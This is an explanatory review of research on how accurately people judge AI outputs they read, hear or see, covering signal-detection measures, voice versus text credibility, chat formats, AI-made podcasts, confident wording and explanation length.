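# How reliably people perceive and judge AI outputs they read, see, hear or feel

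## Three kinds of judgement and how their accuracy is measured

People read a chatbot's answers, hear a voice assistant speak, see generated pictures or the areas a diagnostic program colours on a scan, and feel a warning system vibrate in a driver's seat. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study how reliably people judge such outputs, including how often readers notice a false statement, listeners recognise a cloned voice, or radiologists overrule a wrong mark. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Such oversight offers little protection if the overseer cannot tell a faulty output from a sound one.

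The *channel* of an output is the sense and form through which it reaches the user: written text, image, video, speech, other sound or touch. Its *presentation* is everything about how a system shows or voices it that could change without changing the content, such as page layout or tone of voice.

### Correct, synthetic, good

A user can judge whether an output is correct, whether it is synthetic (made by a machine), and whether it is good. People who do well at one of these tasks may fail at another.

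Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked the same 697 people two of the questions. The participants read tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users had written half of the collection, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written the other half. Participants correctly classified 91% of the false tweets and 78% of the true ones. They correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a tweet half the time, which is no better than guessing. Some of the false tweets, such as those claiming the Earth is flat, were easy to recognise as false, but this did not help participants tell who had written them.

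In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication, evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases. They could probably tell from the length, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. Length doesn't show whether the advice is right, though, and knowing the source may not make people more careful. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) had 99 Polish students each read one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health. Students who recognised that an AI was involved rated its credibility at 4.11 out of 7 on average, and those who thought two humans were talking rated it at 4.18. The study shows no sign that recognising the AI affected credibility, though a sample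 this small could miss a modest effect.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can rate an answer highly even when it is inaccurate. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers to patients' questions into high and low accuracy. Lay participants then rated a mixture of these answers and real doctors' answers without knowing the source. They called the low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the doctors were writing for a web forum and some of their answers are terse and misspelt, but this also illustrates that the raters responded to how good an answer seemed. Readers can likewise judge a poem good without recognising that it is synthetic. In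 an experiment that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises, readers identified the origin of poems with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than chance, and rated the AI-generated ones higher for rhythm and beauty.

Many experiments ask people only whether an item is "real or fake". In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object that this wording conflates origin with truth, since an AI paraphrase of a true news story is synthetic but accurate. Their participants rated source and authenticity on separate sliders.

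### What each channel allows a checker to do

Checking a written summary against a report differs from checking a spoken one, even if the words are identical. A reader can go back to a figure, jump to the relevant paragraph and put the two documents side by side, while a listener has to remember the figure or replay the recording. Two photographs can be viewed together, but two voices played at once are hard to make out, so a listener compares the second recording with a memory of the first. Video combines these difficulties. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) observes that scoring a teaching video takes repeated viewing and careful comparison of the narration with the pictures and the learning objectives.

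| Channel | Does it stay available? | Can the user skim it? | Can two versions sit side by side? | What would serve as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Yes | Yes | Yes | A source document |
| Image | Yes | Yes, though small faults need a search | Yes | The scene, or the unedited file |
| Video | On replay | Pictures partly, soundtrack hardly | Still frames only, in practice | The event, or the unedited recording |
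| Speech | On replay | Hardly | No | A source text, or the speaker's real voice |
| Other sound | Usually not | No | No | The event or reading behind the sound |
| Touch | Usually not | No | No | The event or reading behind the signal |

The last column depends on the situation as much as on the channel. A reader with the source document open can check a summary line by line. Someone looking at a supposed news photograph usually has no original to compare it with. A blind user given a description of a picture has the picture but cannot see it to check the description.

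### Sensitivity and leaning

Suppose a reviewer has to flag faulty outputs. The *hit rate* H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of fault-free outputs that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, combines the two. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the standard formulas:

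d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and it is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions. When the task is to detect "faulty" or "synthetic" items, a positive c means the reviewer leans towards answering "fine" or "real", and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards "faulty" or "synthetic".

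Percent correct mixes the two quantities and can hide the leaning completely. The participants of Spitale and colleagues recognised 63% of the human tweets as human and 37% of the synthetic ones as synthetic. Counting synthetic tweets as the signal, H is 0.37 and F is 1 − 0.63, which is also 0.37. That gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about 0.33. The participants answered "human" 63% of the time whoever had written the tweet. Their overall score was 50% only because the collection held equal numbers of each. With nine human tweets for every synthetic one, the same people with the same inability would have scored 60%. For the truth of the tweets the same calculation gives a d′ of about 2.1. (Both values come from group averages, so they only approximate what a typical individual would show.)

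Percent correct is a nearly worthless measure of accuracy when most of the texts come from one source, human or machine. About 98% of the texts in the study by Loth and colleagues were machine-written, so a participant who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time. The imbalance also weakens the study's comparison of human and machine texts.

Measuring d′ and c separately also helps show what training changes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36 and c barely changed after a course built on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. With so few real images, the course could have just taught analysts to say "AI" more often, which would have shifted c.

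The formulas break down when a reviewer catches every fault or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound outputs. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that researchers can avoid that assumption when people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Each step of the rating scale serves as a separate threshold, and plotting H against F at every step produces a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of faulty from sound outputs.

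### Belief, confidence and ease

*Discernment* is how far a person's ratings or decisions separate accurate outputs from inaccurate ones. Someone who gives every output the same rating has no discernment, however high or low that rating is. In the experiment by Rządeczka and colleagues, students gave the scientifically accurate dialogue an average credibility rating of 5.30, compared with 3.73 for a moderately pseudoscientific version and 3.36 for one that invoked electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles. But their stated willingness to share the dialogue did not differ significantly between the versions.

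*Overreliance* means accepting or acting on an AI output that is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures it using signal detection theory, in cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. In a study of error-spotting, a false alarm is suspecting an output that is correct, so the term's meaning depends on what the researchers treated as the signal.

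*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Shekar and colleagues' participants were badly calibrated when judging the source of medical answers. They were right about half the time, and on the doctors' answers their confidence averaged 3.94 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. People with poor sensitivity can still be well calibrated if they know they are guessing. Spitale and colleagues' participants moved closer to this during the survey, as their confidence in their ability to spot AI text fell from 2.69 to 1.70 on a five-point scale before they saw any results. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that immediate feedback can improve both sensitivity and calibration, in a study of 254 Czech speakers.

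*Processing fluency* is how easy a message feels to take in, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. The tweet experiment hints at this effect. Participants judged GPT-3's tweets in about 20 seconds and human ones in about 26, although the lengths were similar. They correctly accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets and 72% of the true human ones, and correctly rejected 89% of its false tweets and 92% of the false human ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for the human ones, so participants told true from false almost equally well in both sets. The criterion was −0.41 for human tweets and −0.12 for GPT-3's, which means participants were more inclined to accept GPT-3's tweets, whether true or false. The tweets also differed in content, so fluency is a plausible but unproven cause.

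*Social presence* is the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. A user may know that a voice comes from a machine and still feel spoken to, which makes the idea important for spoken answers.

### Catching planted errors: the EduPanel experiment

EduPanel is an AI judge that Dong and colleagues built to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points from the actual scores. They compared 26 of these planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of the reference.

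Average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores, so the experts had some discernment. Counting an agreement of 1 or 2 as a flag, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. Then:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13

c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

The experts could tell correct scores from wrong ones moderately well, but they were strongly biased towards judging scores correct. A reviewer with the same sensitivity and no bias would catch about 71% of the errors but also flag 29% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77, close to the 0.79 implied by the experts' d′ of 1.13. The experts caught larger errors more often, from 29% of two-point errors to 55% of four-point errors.

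Some conditions favoured the reviewers. The instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong, and the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The experts could all miss an error that couldn't be verified this way. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct before the AI judge flagged it. Some "false alarms", however, may be differences of opinion, because the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately with one another.

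About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were faulty. Most systems people use are wrong less often, so a smaller share of reviewers' flags would be correct. If 5% of 1,000 outputs were faulty and reviewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would catch 22 of the 50 faulty outputs and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 117 flags, 22 would be correct.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Share of flags that are right |
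|---|---|
| 25% (about the rate in the experiment) | 59% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% |

When 5% of outputs are faulty, an output that passes the review still has about a 3% chance of being faulty. The reviewers would be right 88% of the time, while a colleague who approved everything without looking would be right 95% of the time.

Noticing an error is also a separate step from acting on it. The experts' agreement ratings clearly distinguished planted errors from correct AI scores, but the experts revised their own scores at almost the same rate in both cases, 21% for planted errors and 17% for correct scores. The 21% is a share of all planted errors, including those the experts missed. A low rate is not a failure in itself, because each expert had already given an independent score, and keeping it is the right response to bad advice. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards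 the false score. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, but practice may explain part of the gain because no comparison group rated twice without the AI. This setup protected the experts from bad advice because their own scores stood unless they changed them. If the AI's score stands unless somebody overrides it, a reviewer who disagrees with a wrong score but does nothing lets the error through.

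## Hearing an answer compared with reading it

Smart speakers, phone assistants and the voice modes of chatbots read out answers that could also appear as text on a screen. In several experiments, people found an answer more credible when they heard it than when they read the same words. In some of these experiments, listeners were also worse than readers at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

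### Why a spoken answer might get less scrutiny

One reason is that a listener has to notice contradictions from memory while the voice continues, whereas a reader can look back. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes an answer about appendicitis that lists the most common symptoms and then, in the next sentence, claims that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms.

People may also trust a talking machine as they would a conversation partner. They generally assume that a conversation partner is trying to tell the truth, an expectation the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) suggests that users carry this expectation over to machines that converse. A human-like voice encourages this, but a chatbot that appears to type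 its reply might too, so the explanation is not limited to sound.

*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a review of research on spoken misinformation, reports that speech rate, loudness, changes in pitch and hesitations all influence whether listeners think a speaker is truthful. Relying on these cues makes some sense with human speakers, who tend to slow down and stumble before a surprising word. But speech software sets the pace and pitch of a synthetic voice, which can deliver a doubtful claim without faltering. Sound quality also affects how listeners judge a speaker, though it has nothing to do with what the speaker knows. Scientific American reports an experiment by Newman and Schwarz in which people heard the same clip of a researcher in better or worse sound quality, and found the researcher less qualified and less convincing when the sound was poor.

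These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is that speech is gone once it is spoken, keeping the text on the screen should solve it. If the conversational setting causes the problem, a text-only chatbot should cause it too. If the voice itself is persuasive, adding a voice to text that the user can still read should make the text more credible.

Memory research gives some reason to doubt the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language modality influences risk perception* that people tend to recall spoken information better than written information over short periods, especially its order. But remembering what a voice said is a different task from comparing two of its statements while it is still talking.

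### The same answers as a page, a chat and a voice

Anderl and colleagues tested the conversational explanation against the others in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. They analysed data from 556 people in the first and 666 in the second, all recruited in the UK in 2023. Participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers as a static encyclopedia page, another watched a screen recording of a chatbot typing them out, and a third watched a video of a voice assistant speaking them. In the first experiment, the three formats looked or sounded like Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa.

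Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the other half contained two to four factual mistakes or contradictions. For instance, an answer about meeting a wolf correctly advised making loud noises, but as a way to avoid being noticed. For each topic, some participants received the accurate version and others the version with errors. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was.

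In both experiments, listeners rated the answers as more credible than readers of the encyclopedia page did. In the first experiment, listeners' credibility ratings were also about 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of people who watched the chatbot, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the second. Format had a fairly large effect in the first experiment and a smaller one in the second (partial eta squared of 0.11 and 0.03, the share of variation due to format once the other factors in the analysis are set aside).

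Listeners were also worse than readers of the page at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, as measured by the gap between their ratings of the two. This was true both times, though the effect of format was small (partial eta squared of 0.03 and 0.02). The difference matters because higher credibility can do harm when it goes to inaccurate answers.

| Discernment compared between | First experiment | Second experiment |
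|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Lower for voice (p < 0.001) | Lower for voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and typing chatbot | Lower for voice (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |
| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Lower for chatbot (p = 0.029) |

The chatbot did about as well as the page in the first experiment, but about as badly as the voice in the second. Anderl and colleagues think it belongs somewhere in between, because its users benefit from reading but are misled by the conversational style. That is plausible, since a format in the middle could easily differ significantly from the voice in one sample and from the page in the next.

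A change of topics doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. The second experiment dropped the questions about wolves and the number of bones in the body. On the bones question, people had found the inaccurate answer slightly more credible than the accurate one when it came from the chatbot or the voice. Dropping that question should have improved the chatbot's results compared with the page, but they got worse.

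The brand names didn't matter either. Half of the participants in the second experiment saw or heard versions with no brand, and their ratings followed the same pattern. When asked about sources in general, participants said online encyclopedias were more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants. Trusting chatbots less in general apparently did not make people sceptical of the particular answer they saw or heard.

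#### Testing the explanations

After the last answer, participants rated how easy the information was to understand, how much mental effort they put in, how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being, and how much they enjoyed it. They rated effort from 0 to 100 and the rest from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Voice | Typing chatbot | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding, first experiment | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
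| Ease of understanding, second experiment | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Mental effort, first experiment | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Mental effort, second experiment | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Social presence, first experiment | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Social presence, second experiment | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Enjoyment, first experiment | 4.60 | 4.96 | 5.24 |
| Enjoyment, second experiment | 4.32 | 4.99 | 4.53 |

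The voice was the hardest format to follow, so processing fluency can't explain why people found it more credible. People who found the answers easier to understand did rate them as more credible, as the theory predicts, but that should have favoured the text. Once the researchers took ease and enjoyment into account, the voice's advantage over the chatbot grew.

Listeners didn't report trying significantly less hard than readers, either. But this is weak evidence that they checked the answers just as carefully, because following a voice also takes effort, and the question didn't separate the effort of understanding an answer from the effort of looking for faults in it.

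Social presence fits the results better, because it was higher for both conversational formats than for the page, and people who reported more of it found the answers more credible. But it was no higher for the voice than for the silent chatbot, so it can't explain why the voice was more credible than the chatbot in the first experiment. The researchers also measured these feelings without manipulating them, so something else could have produced both the feelings and the judgments of credibility.

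The remaining explanation is that speech disappears as it is heard, but neither experiment tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving some listeners a transcript or a way to jump back to an earlier sentence, then measuring whether their discernment recovered. The comparison between the two text formats has a similar gap, because the chatbot's words appeared at typing speed in a video. The chatbot therefore differed from the page in pace as well as in conversational style.

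Participants only watched or listened to somebody else's exchange. Anderl and colleagues expect the conversational effect to be stronger in a real conversation because social presence would grow. It could also be weaker, since a user who hears something odd can ask the assistant to repeat or explain it. The ratings also don't show whether participants found an error, because nobody asked them to point one out. A participant may have rated the wolf answer low because of its contradiction or just because the advice seemed strange.

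About 7% of participants in each experiment looked the answers up online, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The share did not differ significantly between formats.

### Does a voice add credibility of its own?

An earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, compared a smart speaker with a search engine. Gaiser and Utz told participants (399 in the first experiment and 398 in the second) that they would see or hear results from a new service called Yoursearch. Each person received six answers, either as text styled like a search result or as the same text in Alexa's voice. Half of the answers contained false information, such as a recommendation to feed a wolf. Each answer named a reputable source such as a public authority, a less reputable one such as a lifestyle magazine, or no source.

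People generally found the spoken answers more credible than the written ones. Inaccuracies and missing sources both lowered credibility less in speech than in text, especially among people who cared little about the topic. The finding about missing sources matters in practice because voice assistants often don't name a source. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, who could not identify where most of Alexa's answers came from.

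These results agree with those of Anderl and colleagues, but the two papers are not fully independent. Utz worked on both, both come from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, and they share some questions. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), the IWM's summary of Gaiser's doctoral thesis, reports that users like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers. It belongs to the same line of research, so a replication by another group would be more informative.

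*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), from a separate project, tests the effect of voice more cleanly. In this experiment, 2,165 US adults clicked a button to put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Everyone saw the answers as text, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and attributed more human-like qualities to the system. They could also reread the text, so the difficulty of going back over speech can't explain the difference.

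However, the voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The effect it did have was stronger for health questions and weaker for medication and careers. The researchers also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system", which made no difference to how human-like it seemed. Using "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but did the reverse for careers. The researchers did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so the experiment shows that a voice makes people more inclined to accept an answer, but not whether it makes them worse at spotting errors.

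Human voices can have a similar effect. Across three experiments, Geipel and colleagues had 984 people read or listen to the advantages and disadvantages of various technologies. In the first experiment, which used unfamiliar technologies such as vaccine strips, readers rated the benefits at 7.19 out of 9 and the risks at 5.57, while listeners rated them at 7.58 and 5.21. The gap between benefit and risk was 1.62 points for readers and 2.37 for listeners. In the second experiment, the gaps were 1.50 and 2.03.

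Listeners also felt more positive about the new technologies, which partly explained their judgements. The third experiment found no effect of speech for familiar technologies such as nuclear energy and pesticides, which people already had opinions about. If the same holds for AI answers, a voice should sway people most on subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to catch a mistake.

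The effect may extend to what people choose. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav found that spoken recommendations for products like blenders and beer influenced people more than written ones, including when a computer spoke them.

People don't always judge speech more favourably than text, though. Gaiser and Utz review earlier studies that found people judged online news more favourably as text than as audio or video. In a 2021 study of messaging apps, participants found videos more credible than text, but audio and text equally credible. Much of this older work concerned news from human journalists. Readers might also compare an article with other articles, while a smart speaker gives a single answer.

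### A chat format without a voice

If conversation lowers people's guard, a written chat should too. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) tested this on 405 people in Poland, many of them students. Each person read four health texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. Two texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C does not prevent infections. Two were false, one promoting urine therapy and the other claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

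| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The chat format raised the credibility ratings of the false texts and left those of the true texts about the same, so discernment fell by roughly half. Average credibility did not differ significantly between the chat and the article, so a researcher who looked only at the average might have concluded that the chat format was harmless.

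The false texts did not convince readers in any format, and even on the forum the average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. Format affected only how firmly readers rejected the texts. How often people used chatbots was unrelated to how credible they found the ChatGPT texts (r = 0.01).

All of the texts were still images, so a chat can reduce discernment even when the words don't appear at typing speed. This supports the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues over the first. But the formats differed in more than conversational style. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise, which may be why discernment was lowest for the forum. The forum result also shows that reduced discernment isn't limited to AI. Only two of the texts were false, so other myths might give a different result.

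Making the conversation less obvious might remove the effect. Anderl and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huschens and colleagues, which played down ChatGPT's conversational character and found no difference in credibility between text shown in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's interface and as plain text.

### When an assistant reports missing information

Conversation can also make people more suspicious. In the first experiment in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024), 1,811 people imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a listing from the review site Yelp, in which the restaurant's hygiene grade was blank or marked as not reported. Others heard a phone call in which the restaurant's host said there was no grade or refused to share it. Those who heard the call were much less willing to eat there, and were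 more likely to remember afterwards that the grade was missing. People who got both were less sceptical than those who only heard the call.

The second experiment, with 905 people, replaced the host with the Google Assistant, which reported that the owner had decided not to disclose the grade. People were again less willing to eat there than with the Yelp listing, whether they heard the assistant or read the exchange as a chat, but the drop was larger when they heard it. A third experiment, with 801 people, used a dog walker who had not enabled customer references. The wording was the same on screen and in the assistant's voice, and listeners were again less willing than readers to hire the dog walker and better at remembering what was missing.

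This is compatible with the finding that people are less critical of spoken answers, because participants in the second and third experiments doubted the restaurant and the dog walker, not the assistant. A listener who concludes that a restaurant has something to hide must first believe the assistant's report that the owner withheld the grade, and could easily accept everything else the assistant says.

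The assistant also mentioned the omission aloud. A reader can skim past a missing grade in a listing, but a listener hears every item in turn. Speech might therefore be a good way to deliver warnings that people tend to skip. It would not help people notice that an answer had left out a side effect or an exception unless the assistant mentioned the omission.

Gurney and colleagues also found that when the restaurant's host paused before refusing to give the grade, people became even less willing to eat there and more likely to mention hygiene when explaining their decision. Listeners evidently took the pause to mean the host had something to hide. A voice assistant could in principle use pauses or phrases such as "I'm not sure" to mark the claims it is likely to get wrong. None of these researchers tested whether that would help listeners catch errors. Pauses could also backfire, because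 a delay caused only by a slow connection would make a correct answer seem doubtful.

### Talking with a live system

Nearly all of this evidence comes from recordings, screenshots and prepared answers. In an experiment by Tessitore et al., participants used ChatGPT themselves, by text or by speech, to work through story-based tasks, and then answered a nine-item questionnaire about trust. The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful, useful and easy to use they found ChatGPT, or in how much they doubted its accuracy. The speech group scored higher on only one item, general trust in technological systems (p = 0.019, d = 0.59).

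That one difference could be luck. If the nine items were independent, the chance of at least one reaching a p-value that low without any real effect would be about 16%. The absence of other differences isn't strong evidence that none exist. The reported figures imply around 65 participants if the researchers compared two groups of equal size, and a study that small would often miss a moderate effect. The questionnaire asked about trust after the conversation and did not record whether people noticed mistakes during it.

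It is still unclear how much of the effect found with recordings carries over to voice modes where users can interrupt and ask follow-up questions. An experiment could test this by planting errors in a live assistant's answers and comparing how often people challenge them when speaking and when typing.

### AI-made podcasts

Some programs, such as Google's NotebookLM, turn a document into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. Students and professionals can use them to listen to a paper instead of reading it. The audio combines human-like voices with a conversational style and lasts much longer than an assistant's answer.

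Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, examined whether such conversations stick to their source. In one example they give, a NotebookLM podcast about a well-known 2017 paper on language models mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017, so the paper can't have mentioned it. The remark is true but unfaithful to the document, and it would misinform a listener who wants to know what the paper contains.

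For a wider test, the researchers had several language models write podcast scripts from 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that also wrote some of the scripts, scored each conversational turn from 1 (no support in the document) to 5 (full support). Its own scripts got the highest average, 3.89. A model may score its own writing too generously, but Qwen2.5-72B, another of the script writers, also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when used as the judge. Scripts based on academic papers had the lowest average (3.38) and those based on policy documents the highest (4.05). These averages don't show how many statements were unsupported, and newer models may do better. The automatic scores matched human ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.63.

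Those raters worked from written transcripts. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors listeners notice in an AI-made podcast. The experiments with voice assistants suggest that listeners would miss more errors than readers of the same script. But those experiments used short answers, and it is unclear whether listeners would become less attentive or more suspicious over a longer recording.

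Some features of podcasts probably make claims harder to check. Chun and colleagues point out that people listen to podcasts continuously, without the links or warning labels that can accompany a written post. Speakers also spread a claim over several turns, with one stating it and the other qualifying it, so a listener may have to combine remarks made minutes apart. When Chun and colleagues had a program judge claims in transcripts of spoken dialogues, it did better with more context. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.68 with only the preceding 15 seconds and 0.71 with the whole dialogue.

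Developers can remove some errors before anyone hears them. Dutta and colleagues trained a smaller model to flag unsupported turns as the script is being written, so the main model can rewrite them. This raised GPT-4o's average from 4.2 to 4.4 on test documents similar to those in the original collection, and from 4.0 to 4.4 on other kinds of document. The flagging model was better at recognising supported turns than unsupported ones, with F1 scores of 80% and 67%, so some unsupported statements would still reach the listener.

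## Tone, length and layout of written answers

Written answers, like spoken ones, have features that affect how convincing they are but not whether they are true. A language model can word a claim firmly or cautiously, explain it briefly or at length, credit it to "research" or arrange it under headings, and the page may show a photograph beside it. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers have to change it without changing the content. This is easier with tone than with length, because swapping "might" for "definitely" barely alters the content, whereas a longer explanation nearly always adds to it.

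### Confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested confident wording on 800 people from Amazon's online workforce. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind it. After two people had checked the reasoning for faults, the researchers left some of it intact and edited one fault into the rest: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

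They then randomly assigned each explanation one of three wordings. The hedged wording used terms such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". The steps of the argument stayed the same, and the researchers checked that the edits hadn't changed other features such as length.

When people were asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, 50.4% said yes if the wording was hedged, 47.0% if it was neutral and 40.5% if it was confident. In the statistical analysis, confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. The wording barely changed people's agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. Trust averaged 2.56 out of 7 for hedged wording and 2.70 for the other two.

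Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. The three percentages appear to include explanations without faults, because people reported an error in 15.5% of those and about 58% of the faulty ones, and only a mixture of the two gives an overall rate of around 46%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would suggest that people became less willing to report errors, not less able to detect them. The effect was largest for missing steps, so at least part of the drop probably comes from missed faults.

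The kind of fault mattered much more than the tone.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | d′ compared with faultless reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The d′ values are again approximations from group percentages. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but a text with a missing step still reads smoothly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

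People who missed a fault in the reasoning trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who read faultless reasoning (3.23). Trust was 1.99 among those who reported the fault. Noticing the fault may have lowered their trust, or people who distrusted the system from the start may have looked harder for faults.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a language model's explanations without changing its answers, so the extra words couldn't make an answer more correct. The model first chose its answer to an exam or trivia question. The researchers then had it explain that answer at normal length or in as few words as possible, or they showed the answer with no explanation. The normal-length explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.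 An answer with no explanation was about nine words long.

Each of the 179 participants judged 40 answers, estimating the probability that each was right. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in short explanations than in bare answers. The Bayes factor for the first difference was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. The evidence for the second difference was stronger, with a Bayes factor of over 100. The longer text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, both barely better than guessing.

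A model can usually produce reasons for an answer it has already chosen, but their quality is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In one of the physics questions, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. One of its short explanations was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. Momentum is conserved, and the carts have the same velocity because they are stuck together. The explanation would have seemed plausible to readers who didn't know the physics, while those who did would have rejected it, and perhaps the correct answer too.

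Most participants couldn't judge the content themselves. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. The experiment therefore shows how length affects non-specialists like these, and a specialist might use the extra detail to find a mistake. It also doesn't show whether people responded to the number of words or the number of reasons, which could be tested by padding a short explanation with repetition.

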